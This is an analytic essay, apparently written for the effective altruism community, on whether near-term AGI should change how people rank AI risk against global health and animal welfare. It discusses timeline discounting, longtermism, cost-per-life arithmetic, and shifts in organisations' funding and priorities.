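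Malaria nets do well on this test. They last about three years, so nearly all the deaths they prevent would have happened soon. If the benefit is spread evenly over those three years, the nets keep about 81% of their value even if AGI wipes out all later benefits. They probably keep more in practice, because a child saved in 2027 is still alive when AGI arrives and, if AGI goes well, may have a longer and richer life than anyone now expects. If AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, it takes away less than a tenth of the years the net was expected to add. In the 2022 forum discussion *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation wrote that AGI timelines made no difference to their daily work, which seems reasonable given the table.

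Deworming, which belongs to the same cause, does much worse with an earlier arrival date because most of its estimated benefit comes from higher earnings when the treated children grow up. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (2022) examined GiveWell's discount rate, then 4% a year, of which 1.4 percentage points covered the chance of major changes in the world. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 implies a yearly chance of about 3.8% from AI alone. Raising the discount rate to 7% would have cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by about 45%. Readers pointed out that the loss would be smaller if AI took years to affect the poorest countries, as it might. But if AI did make those countries rich, a little extra income would be worth less to the people who had been treated.

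Laws on farm animals vary more in how soon they help. A ban on cages that takes effect next year starts to help almost immediately, while one with a phase-in period to 2040 may never help. Vaintrob and West started with an estimate that companies' welfare pledges in Poland would stay relevant for a median of 37 years, and a rough allowance for AI reduced it to nine. They don't strongly endorse the nine-year figure, but they recommend heavily discounting any ordinary project that takes ten years or more to help animals. A law might outlast a company's pledge, because governments could keep much of their legal code through the transition to AGI.

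Policy reform that takes 15 years sits near the bottom of the table, at 21% if AGI destroys all its value and 60% if AGI destroys half. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on the reform. A campaign to reform a country's pension system could easily become pointless if AGI transformed the labour market. Stronger courts or fairer elections might become more valuable, because they would limit what a government could do with powerful AI. People who campaigned against slavery before industrialisation did good that lasted into a very different economy. But reformers should be able to explain why their reform would survive, rather than just hope that it will.

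### Should people who work on AI act as if AGI is near?

People who have already chosen to work on AI also disagree about which arrival date to plan for. Many think they should plan for an early date even if a later one is more likely. If AGI arrives in 2028, few people will have prepared for it, so each person's work will count for more than it would with a 2045 arrival, which would give governments and many more researchers two decades to help.

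Ryan Greenblatt gave further reasons to focus on early AGI in a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*. He argued that early AGI is more dangerous and that it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's. He added that work aimed at an early date tends to stay useful if AGI comes late, but that the reverse is less true. Greenblatt put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

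William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this view in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They separate how likely a date is from how much good a person's work would do if that date were correct, which they call leverage. For work to stop AI from taking over,

leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if AI does not take over

People who favour early dates usually consider only the reduction in risk, and even by that measure the answer isn't obvious. Effective altruism has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would make it two to six times as large. People would also understand the problem better, and a slower takeoff might let them hire AI workers they could trust. But governments would probably be doing more about the risk by then, so others could add less.

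The value of the future also depends on when AGI arrives. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future if AI does not take over.

| Year AI research becomes fully automated | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 21% | 4.4% |
| 2035 | 27% | 6.8% |
| 2045 | 14% | 4.3% |

MacAskill and Taylor would both prefer AGI to arrive in 2035 rather than 2027 or 2045. In 2027, a very fast takeoff could let a handful of people seize power. By 2045, China would be more likely to lead in AI, and they think extreme concentration of power is more likely if it does. Their estimates are guesses, and each of Taylor's is three to five times MacAskill's. They say they could have favored a different date if they had made the estimates on another day.

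If the estimates are right, a researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start immediately would plausibly manage this. They doubt that funders would, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, and they advise funders to plan for dates closer to 2035. They tentatively suggest planning for about 2045 to people trying to improve a future without an AI takeover, for example by preventing coups that use AI. That work only matters if AI does not take over, which they think is more likely when AGI comes late.

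Forethought published this in January 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic led many forecasters to expect automated research sooner. An early date now seems more likely, but that doesn't give someone who has yet to start any more influence. If AI automates its own research in 2027, a student who begins a doctorate now will be too late, but a security engineer already at an AI company might still accomplish a lot.

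To see how probability and leverage combine, suppose a safety researcher can choose between a quick project, such as testing next year's models, and building a new field of research.

| | Value if AGI comes early | Value if AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 2 | 1 |
| Field-building | 0.2 | 3 |

If p is the chance that AGI comes early, the quick project has an expected value of 2p + (1 − p), and field-building has 0.2p + 3(1 − p). The quick project is better when

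1 + p > 3 − 2.8p

which means when p is above about 53%. At 50% the two are almost equal, at 1.5 and 1.6. At 20% field-building is worth twice as much.

The value of each project matters as much as the probability of early AGI. If early AGI were so neglected that the quick project would be worth 4 instead of 2 if AGI came early, the researcher should choose it at any probability above 34%. If the new field would be worth 10 if AGI came late, the researcher should choose the quick project only at a probability above 83%. "Act as if AGI is near" is therefore good advice for some people whose median estimate is well after 2030 and bad advice for some who expect AGI in 2029, depending on what they could do with the extra time.

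### Planning for more than one date

Ord recommends planning for the whole range of possible dates. In *Broad Timelines* he considers writing a book that would take about five years to have much effect. He estimates a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, which leaves the book with 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses that, even after allowing for AI, someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time, because it is often several times better than their next best option.

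In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord allows that a slower project might lose as much as half its value. That loss would still be small if the project could do 10 or 100 times as much good as a quicker one. He also warns against choosing a project to avoid feeling foolish later, because a project that AGI makes obsolete may still have been the right choice when it began.

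The arithmetic is right, but the multipliers are hard to know in advance. Ord's examples include Giving What We Can, which has passed 10,000 members in 17 years, and the field of AI governance, which barely existed a decade ago. Both succeeded, but plenty of other organisations and research fields never grew, and somebody starting one today can't tell whether it will. A claimed multiplier of ten should be discounted for the chance of failure before any discount for AGI.

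Planning for a late arrival also changes what people should do now. By 2035, different companies might lead the field, China's chip industry might be stronger, and mass unemployment might have made voters want to slow AI down. Ord would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on today's politicians and executives. He would also avoid statements that would discredit people worried about AI if nothing dramatic happened for ten years.

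Ord wants people to specialise rather than each prepare for every date. Those who can achieve something now would do it, while others would spend a decade founding institutions or rising through government. This makes sense because returns usually diminish. Even if 2028 is the most important year to plan for, the first few teams working on emergency plans for it probably each add more than the fiftieth.

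Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early AGI, while people already working on AI risk may be betting on it too heavily. A reader of *Broad Timelines* disagreed about the second group, arguing that many of them research problems other than alignment without asking how anyone would solve those problems if AGI came soon, and that too few are trying to delay AGI. Mowshowitz addresses both complaints by calling a plan bad if it needs more time than AGI in 2027 would allow, or if it has no fallback should AGI take longer. Few single projects could pass this test, so it is more useful for judging a community's plans as a whole.

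If a mix of projects is the right response to uncertainty, more precise forecasts may not be worth much. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), by a policy researcher then working at OpenAI, argues that most useful steps are the same for any reasonable date. Governments need competent staff and companies need better ways to assess risks, whether AGI is 10 or 30 years away. The researcher had correctly expected large improvements in text and image generation between 2020 and 2022, but says knowing this in advance did not help people prepare very much. The researcher also argues that forecasts had already served their main purpose of persuading people to take AGI seriously.

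In the invented choice between a quick project and field-building, a forecast is valuable only if it might move somebody's estimate across the 53% line. Raising the chance of early AGI from 60% to 80%, or from 10% to 30%, would not change the decision. In 2022 few people were near such a line. Now some forecasters expect automated AI research in 2027 while others put AGI around 2050, a difference large enough to affect whether a student should start a doctorate or a donor should spend everything within three years. A one-year difference in the median, such as 2031 or 2032, would hardly matter to that student.

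### Adapting other causes

People who stay in other causes can still change their plans. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (2025) argues that health and animal charities should ask whether each project would survive a transformation of the economy and government, and that projects that wouldn't are unlikely to be the best use of money. A charity may need only small changes, such as putting the fastest benefits first, avoiding commitments that pay off only after 2040, or using AI to do its existing work more cheaply.

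Animal advocates have discussed this more than most. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem* (2026) summarises 96 papers, videos and other sources on AI and animals, but describes the area as very new. Vaintrob and West, whose review took about two days, favour raising money from people who have invested in AI, and using AI for work that produces results quickly, such as checking whether companies keep their welfare pledges. They are much more doubtful about trying to shape the distant future of farming. They expect some technology to replace farm animals, as tractors replaced oxen, leaving wild animals as the more likely source of suffering.

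Vaintrob and West make an exception for decisions that could become permanent. For example, the US Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products, and a similar rule enforced by AI could keep factory farms running after people had stopped wanting the meat. They would watch for such rules, though they know of no concrete opportunity to stop one. They also consider asking AI companies to train models to care about "sentient beings" and not only humans. But the wording might not carry over to later systems, and competition might matter more than an AI's values, just as it now makes cruelty-free farms hard to run.

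The two analyses differ on precision farming, which uses sensors and software to manage animals. Clatterbuck and arvomm think AI could make it more valuable to outlaw harmful kinds of precision farming, because AI could make them more common. Vaintrob and West advise against campaigning on precision farming, because new rules would take years to win and AGI might make them obsolete soon afterwards. Their objection largely wouldn't apply to a campaign that could win a ban within two years. If a ban would take until 2040, its supporters would have to show that it would still apply to whatever farming existed by then.

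## Does the ranking depend on concern for future generations?

Effective altruists first became concerned about existential risks through an argument about future generations. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every generation that might have followed. Todd illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars. One kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, and the other kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if later generations count too.

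Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. At one generation per century, the next 100 million years would include a million more generations. Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations' interests should be a key moral priority. Strong longtermism, which MacAskill is less confident about, is the view that it should be *the* key priority.

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on the argument. If Earth supported a billion people for another billion years, and each person lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save

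10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

lives in expectation, which is 100 million. No malaria charity can compete with that.

### Why a near date makes the premise less necessary

If AGI is near, the people it endangers are already alive. *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (Alexander, 2022) argues that misaligned AI might kill anyone under about 50, along with everyone they know. The post relied on Cotra's estimate that transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, dates later than many current forecasts. Alexander thinks longtermists and thoughtful people who plan only for the next century rarely disagree about what to do.

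Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued instead from government policy in *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), an 80,000 Hours podcast. His premise is that US agencies will spend up to $4 million to save a citizen's life. By that standard, the death of every American would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion, and removing a hundredth of Ord's 17% total risk would be worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States alone. This is a good argument that governments should spend more on preventing extinction, but it doesn't show that a donor should choose AI over malaria, because $4 million per life is roughly a thousand times what the best health charities need to save one.

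Some people have changed careers on these grounds. Todd describes Neel Nanda, who was sceptical about longtermism but decided that AGI endangered people alive today. Nanda now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally.

In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill doubted that the two groups would keep agreeing. People who care only about the present might decide that the benefits of aligned AI, perhaps including vastly longer lives, are worth some risk, and try to speed AI up. The two groups would also judge a pause differently. About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.7% of everyone alive. If aligned AI would quickly prevent most deaths, a one-year pause would help people now alive only if it lowered extinction risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A longtermist would accept the pause for a far smaller reduction. MacAskill also worries about AI that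 follows instructions but locks in bad values, which would matter much more to later generations than to this one.

### Counting only people now alive

Suppose that $1 billion lowers the probability of extinction by one in ten thousand, for example from 5% to 4.99%. With 8.3 billion people alive, it saves

8,300,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 830,000

lives in expectation, at about $1,200 each. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives average costs per life saved for grants made in 2022–2024. They range from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets, so on this assumption AI work is about three to five times cheaper.

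| Reduction in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 million | $120 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 830,000 | $1,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 | $12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,300 | $120,000 |

If $1 billion buys a reduction of one in a million, a hundred times smaller, AI work costs more than 20 times as much per life as nets. The two cost the same per life when $1 billion buys a reduction of between 1 in 29,000 and 1 in 46,000, depending on the charity. In 2022 Alexander calculated a similar break-even point, $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction. Alexander thought $30 million could probably buy a much larger reduction, but also that nobody can reliably calculate numbers so small.

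Nobody has measured the reduction in risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since extinction happens once or not at all. But the size of the total risk limits how large a reduction is believable. If the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord estimates, a cut of one in ten thousand (0.01 percentage points) removes a thousandth of it. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, the same cut removes about a fortieth, which seems optimistic for roughly six months of grants at the field's current rate.

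The charities' costs are uncertain too, but much less so. GiveWell explains that extra money often goes to places with less malaria, where each life costs more to save. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (July 2026) reported that GiveWell had lowered its minimum standard for cost-effectiveness by a quarter as its funding grew. If the average cost of saving a life rose to match, the range would be about $4,700 to $7,300. Counting years of life instead of lives would favor the charities. If the average person has 40 years left and a rescued child has 60, AI's advantage shrinks by a third. Both adjustments are small compared with the hundredfold uncertainty about the risk reduction.

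The date of AGI also affects the result, though less than Alexander's warning suggests. If AGI arrives in 2030, nearly everyone now alive will still be at risk. If it arrives in the late 2050s, about a quarter of them will have died of other causes, which raises the cost per life from $1,200 to about $1,600. If it arrived in 2150, almost nobody alive today would benefit, and the case would depend entirely on later generations. The argument therefore depends on AGI arriving within present lifetimes, but it doesn't have to arrive within a few years.

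### Is a dangerous future worth less?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count as much as present ones. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that even so, a high risk of extinction makes reducing it less valuable than longtermists think. Suppose each century of human existence is worth v and carries the same extinction risk r. Surviving this century is then worth v/r, including all the later centuries humanity can expect. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of survival rises by f × r, so

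gain = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given percentage does not depend on how high the risk is, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter future to protect. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of one century of human life, whether the risk started at 20% or at 2%. That is a great deal by ordinary standards, but far less than Bostrom's figures.

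Longtermists can avoid this result if humanity is in a "time of perils", meaning that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% a century until the dangerous period ends.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
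| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares the top row to a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, who should do almost anything to survive it. The bottom row is more like a person who faces that chance every day for a year. That person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

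Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall are weak. The hope that humanity will grow wiser is vague. An economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety assumes that consumption causes the danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology. Colonies on Mars would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

A footnote sets aside the most important possibility here, that AI itself might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. If superintelligence came within decades and did this, the dangerous period would be short and the top row would apply. Its early arrival would then both strengthen the longtermist argument and make it less necessary. But the AI would have to remain safe and defend against new weapons faster than it helped people invent them, and nobody has shown that it would.

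Longtermists can also reply that they don't need to be confident in the most favourable case in the table. Somebody who gives it a 10% chance, and otherwise accepts Thorstad's simple model, should value the cut at about 16 centuries, 160 times the simple model's answer. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² people. With that many lives at stake, even a minute chance of lasting safety would dominate the expected value. This is a serious reply for anyone willing to multiply small probabilities by enormous values, but many people aren't willing to do that.

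### Errors in the calculations

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also objects to longtermists' calculations. Bostrom's seemingly small reduction of 10⁻⁸ would require an enormous drop in risk that lasts for ten million centuries, nearly all of them beyond anyone's present control. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, around 100,000 times higher.

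Another mistake is to treat one danger as the only one. Using its most favourable model, a 2017 analysis of a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes estimated a cost of between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculates this with a 20% risk per century from all causes, and assumes that the programme reduces biological risk only in this century. The cost rises to between $250 and $1,000 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for good global health work.

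The remaining mistake is to assume that humanity will fill the space available. MacAskill has imagined 50 quadrillion future people, but fertility is falling almost everywhere. Demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settled at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Longtermists can reply that fertility might recover, or that digital minds might make up most of the future population, but neither is safe to assume.

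Even under the low projection, counting future people would add 20 to 30 billion lives to the 8.3 billion at stake today. If nothing else threatened those future lives, the cost per life would fall from $1,200 to between about $260 and $350. That could change a close decision between AI and malaria, but it would not make the comparison as one-sided as Bostrom's figures do.

Most of these objections don't affect the present-lives calculation, because it gives no value to later centuries. Thorstad concedes that benefits to people alive today may justify some work on existential risk, and that the argument about future risk does little to weaken that case. Other dangers matter only slightly, because even at a 20% risk of extinction per century, fewer than a tenth of the people saved from AI would die in some other extinction within their remaining 40 years.

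Thorstad's doubts about runaway AI progress do affect the calculation. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the growth assumptions behind the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people have too little support. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, his reasons include the diminishing returns to research on drugs and farming, and the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. If these doubts halve someone's estimate of the danger, and also halve the risk reduction that $1 billion can buy, the cost per life doubles to $2,400.

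Estimates differ on whether AI's own research effort would outweigh diminishing returns, so diminishing returns don't settle the matter. Two years after the paper, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This is some evidence against the paper, though a doubling at one company is far short of a singularity. Some dangers, such as the use of AI to make pathogens, don't require a singularity.

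### Tiny probabilities

A donor might accept the arithmetic and still refuse to bet on a very small chance of success. If $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction by one in ten thousand, a $4,500 donation has about a 1 in 2.2 billion chance of preventing it. Its expected value is 3.7 lives, compared with roughly one life if the same amount goes to a GiveWell charity. Some philosophers think people should ignore probabilities this low, and others would give extra weight to avoiding the outcome in which the money achieves nothing.

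The usual answer is that a donation is a share in a joint effort, like a vote. On the same assumption, ten years of grants at the current rate would have about a 1 in 540 chance of preventing extinction, and few people would ignore a chance of that size if their own lives were at stake. This answer works only if donors should judge everyone's contributions together rather than just their own, and philosophers disagree about whether they should. It helps Bostrom's calculation much less, because there even the joint effort has a tiny chance of success.

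### Animals, the worst-off and moral uncertainty

The present-lives calculation leaves out animals. Todd estimates that around a trillion die in factory farms each year, while the movement to end factory farming receives about $400 million a year. One set of campaigns has kept around a billion hens out of cages at a cost of about $85 million over ten years, or about 8.5 cents per hen. In the AI calculation, saving a human life costs $1,200. The same amount spent on these campaigns would have kept about 14,000 hens out of cages. Anyone who thinks that keeping a hen out of a cage is worth more than 1/14,000 as much as saving a person should have preferred to fund the campaigns, though new ones may cost more per hen. For such a donor, the value of humanity's survival also depends on how people treat animals afterward.

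Concern for the worst-off can also change the ranking. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* puts deaths of young children in poorer countries at over four million a year, most of them preventable. Preventing extinction would help everyone, but only about a tenth of the world's people are among the 800 million in extreme poverty, who live on about $1,000 a year. Malaria charities work mainly with very poor people. If saving a life costs $4,500 through a charity and $1,200 through AI work, a donor should choose the charity when saving someone in extreme poverty matters more than about five times as much as saving anyone else. Few people would defend a weight that high for saving a life, but if AI work cost $3,000 per life, a weight of about 1.6 would be enough.

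Other donors aren't sure which moral view is right and divide their money between several, partly because multiplying each view's probability by its stakes would give almost everything to longtermism, however unlikely they thought it was. Alexander compares dividing the money to a parliament in which each view has some of the seats, and suspects that this explains more giving to other causes than any calculation does. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expects more money to be available in future. One of the announcement's two authors thought the safer, better-evidenced grants also helped modestly to diversify between worldviews, while the other thought the ordinary comparison of cost-effectiveness already covered this. A donor who divides their money between moral views can rank AI first and still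 give most of it to other causes.

### Does attention to AGI crowd out present harms?

Critics also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms people suffer now. In *Against jackpot longtermism*, Karpf calls the focus on existential risk "cover for ignoring" problems that will not end humanity, such as inequality, racism and sexism. In the case of AI, the complaint is that legislators and donors will worry about superintelligence while employers use biased software to reject job applicants.

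Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. Because the experiments measured opinions, they provide little evidence about where money and legislators' time go.

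There is less evidence about money. Thorstad writes in *High risk, low reward* that longtermism has drawn donations away from global health. Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments to AI safety and global health have both grown, but that reflects an unusual rise in expected wealth, and neither budget is meant for problems such as biased hiring software. Even where AGI work takes money from work on present harms, a donor would still need to compare how much good each would do. Some measures help with both, such as giving an outside auditor access to a company's models to test them for discrimination and dangerous abilities. Others, such as stopping a model from giving advice about pathogens, don't reduce discrimination in hiring.

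## How have organisations, donors and members changed course, and who objects?

80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016 but still gave career advice on a wide range of problems. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would put its new work into helping the transition to AGI go well. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, few people were working on the risks, and there was still time to act before governments settled the laws. Only about 12 of the 38 episodes on its main podcast feed in 2024 had focused on AI, which staff thought was too few given how urgent they believed the problem was. They planned to raise the share to about 80% over the next two years.

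The organisation left its old articles online and went ahead with publishing its general career guide as a book. It kept listing jobs in other fields but applied a stricter standard to them. It stopped nearly all research into careers unrelated to AI and put less effort into building the effective altruism community.

Many readers were upset, including some who shared its view of AI. One who worked on AI full-time argued that ranking existential risk above everything else probably requires longtermism, and that such a central organisation should not commit itself entirely to one disputed view. This reader also warned about losing recruits. In an earlier *EA Survey*, 31.5% of respondents thought they would probably not have joined effective altruism if it had not worked on the causes that interested them most.

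Staff replied that the risk from AI is high enough to rank first without extreme moral assumptions, and that they would accept a smaller audience if more people chose the right problem. Another reader guessed that campaigns to pause AI might add healthy years of life for about $1 each. That estimate assumes that the campaigns work and that nearly everyone would otherwise die. The critic's point about longtermism is stronger for farm animals than for global health, since AI work can compete with malaria nets even if only people alive today are counted.

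Other readers wanted a separate organisation for AI, because smaller advice services could not quickly replace 80,000 Hours and its thirteen-year reputation. Staff said they might still add a second website. Organisers of a University of Chicago group expected to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice. Someone replied that students were better off knowing the organisation's real opinion than getting "the mere appearance of openness". That seems right, though students who want to work on poverty will get less help.

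One reader also objected to the Metaculus question that 80,000 Hours had cited as evidence. Under its criteria, an AI would count as AGI if it passed some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembled a complicated model car and imitated a person well enough. An AI could do all that and still be unable to replace an office worker. Staff agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said they had included it to show how far forecasts had moved.

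Staff accepted that their reputation might suffer if AI progress slowed, and one added that slower progress would be better for the world. Progress in 2026 has made that reputational harm less likely. Most of the arguments against the narrowing itself never depended on AGI being far away, so this progress does not weaken them. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the wider community, has kept promoting the movement's general principles instead of a single cause.

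### MacAskill's third way

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) describes two attitudes he often encounters. Some people, many of them in AI safety, think effective altruism has done its job and can fade away. Others want it to return to global health, farm animals and effective giving. MacAskill wants the movement to keep those causes but also work on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including many problems that AI safety researchers mostly don't work on.

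His list includes the welfare and legal rights of AI systems, the character that developers give them, AI-driven persuasion, coups by people who control AI, and the rules for using outer space. He suggests that about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones for now, rising to 30% or more. He also suggests that about half of the movement's online debate should be about the transition.

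MacAskill's main reason is that the other fields are more neglected. A technical AI safety researcher can start on about $1 million a year at some employers, including shares in the company, and several fellowships train new researchers. The other fields have almost no training programmes, so one more capable person should make a bigger difference there, but few organisations could hire that person. MacAskill expects most people to take other jobs for now and switch later. He compares these fields to work on AI takeover and biological risks in about 2014.

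He concedes that his case looks weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, since preventing it would then matter more than anything else on the list. He also thinks there is a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass humans within ten years, and treats his own focus as a plan for the next five years.

*The sad decline of effective altruism*, an essay by one of the first people to pledge 10% of their income, calls this programme mostly AI safety under a new name. The author asks why anyone should write laws for outer space now if a well-behaved superintelligence could soon write better ones. This is a good objection to work on space law but a much weaker one to work on preventing coups, because people could use obedient AI to seize power long before anyone trusted a superintelligence to write laws.

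Some funders now support causes on MacAskill's list. Manifund notes that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, runs a fund for digital minds, and that the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic makes grants on AI welfare. Funding for older causes now covers AI too. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million Coefficient Giving call for research and policy work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call does not cover new medical AI tools.

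### Where the money has gone

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, spent most of his time there on global health and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he writes that he kept half-expecting AI progress to slow, and that people with short timelines had made much better predictions than he had. Even so, he warned in his March letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. By September, Coefficient Giving expected its AI giving to nearly triple, to over $1 billion.

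AI safety's share of the organisation's giving rose less steeply. Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem MCF 2025 memo*, put total giving in 2024 at $600 million to $700 million, so the $168 million for AI safety was about a quarter. In 2025, AI safety received $351 million, about a third of a total of just over $1 billion. The 2026 share will probably still be below half, because Coefficient Giving has also promised $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations and is spending more on pandemics and farm animals.

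Funding for global health has grown alongside funding for AI. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) reported that AI and similar priorities were squeezing global health, but Jacco no longer endorsed all of those conclusions after readers supplied grants missing from the data. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026) reports that GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to make about $1 billion or more in 2026. The largest grant Coefficient Giving had ever announced, $276 million co-funded with GiveWell, pays for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million, for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

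These figures don't show what would have happened without the interest in AI. Some of the AI money might otherwise have bought nets. But according to Berger's letter, the future donations behind what Coefficient Giving calls its "one-off surge" for GiveWell would come partly from the AI boom. Global health may lose some money to AI safety and gain some from AI fortunes, and nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

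### What members want

Effective altruists appear less divided in their 2024 survey than the arguments suggest. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, summarises about 1,850 responses. Around 70% of respondents rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and around 70% said the same of global health and poverty, so at least about 40% must have rated both that highly. AI was slightly more likely than global health to be a respondent's single top cause. Global health clearly led the first surveys, in the 2010s, but AI and animal welfare have risen steadily since the survey first included them.

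The survey also asked how the movement should divide its resources. The table compares the answers with Moore's (2026) rough estimates of actual giving, from *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. The survey's categories, "longtermist" and "near-term" causes, match Moore's only approximately.

| | AI and other catastrophic or long-term risks | Global health and other help for people now | Animals |
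|---|---|---|---|
| Average respondent's preferred split, 2024 | 35% | 37% | 24% |
| Highly engaged respondents' preferred split, 2024 | 39% | 30% | 26% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 50% | 35% | 10% |
| All effective giving organisations, 2025 | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| The same without Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 10% | 70% | 5% |

Across all the organisations, catastrophic risks got a slightly smaller share of funding than the average member wanted, and global health got a larger one. The shortfall was largest for animals, which got less than half the share members preferred. Coefficient Giving was largely responsible for the move towards catastrophic risks. Catastrophic risks' share of all giving rose from about 20% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, but without Coefficient Giving it fell from about 20% to 10%. A few smaller funders concentrate on AI. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025),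 the Survival and Flourishing Fund put 86% of that year's money into it.

The survey came before the fast progress of 2026, and members may rate AI higher now.

### Has AGI displaced evidence?

*The sad decline of effective altruism* argues that the movement was once humble and compared charities by their results, but has given that up for ideas that are more fun to discuss. It describes GiveWell as the main exception, with standards that seem as high as ever.

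Effective altruists' funding does not support the claim that they have largely dropped the global poor, though the complaint is fairer if it is about their attention. MacAskill writes that AI safety groups often displace effective altruism groups on university campuses, and 80,000 Hours no longer researches careers in global health.

The objection about evidence is also fair. Moore finds that, apart from Founders Pledge, no impact-focused organisation publicly evaluates charities working on AI risk or pandemics. Donors to global health, by contrast, have had GiveWell's comparisons for well over a decade. An independent evaluator can check whether a research group produced anything useful even if, as supporters of AI safety can reply, nobody can run a trial on human extinction.

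Berger offers some more modest evidence. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a $250,000 grant to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This shows that early grants can build a profession, but it is little evidence of how much safer the profession has made AI.

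### Would an investment bust discredit the idea?

Late in 2025, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicted that AI investment would collapse. It asked effective altruists to respond by rethinking AGI, with the kind of soul-searching that followed the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the movement. The author argued that AI was not making a profit and that optimism about it rested on artificial benchmarks. In a survey of AI experts, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The median AGI forecast on Metaculus had slipped from 2030 to 2033 in less than a year.

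The author feared that believers in near-term AGI would never admit a mistake. They might say that safety measures had held AI back, or push back their predicted date each year, as Elon Musk has done with self-driving cars.

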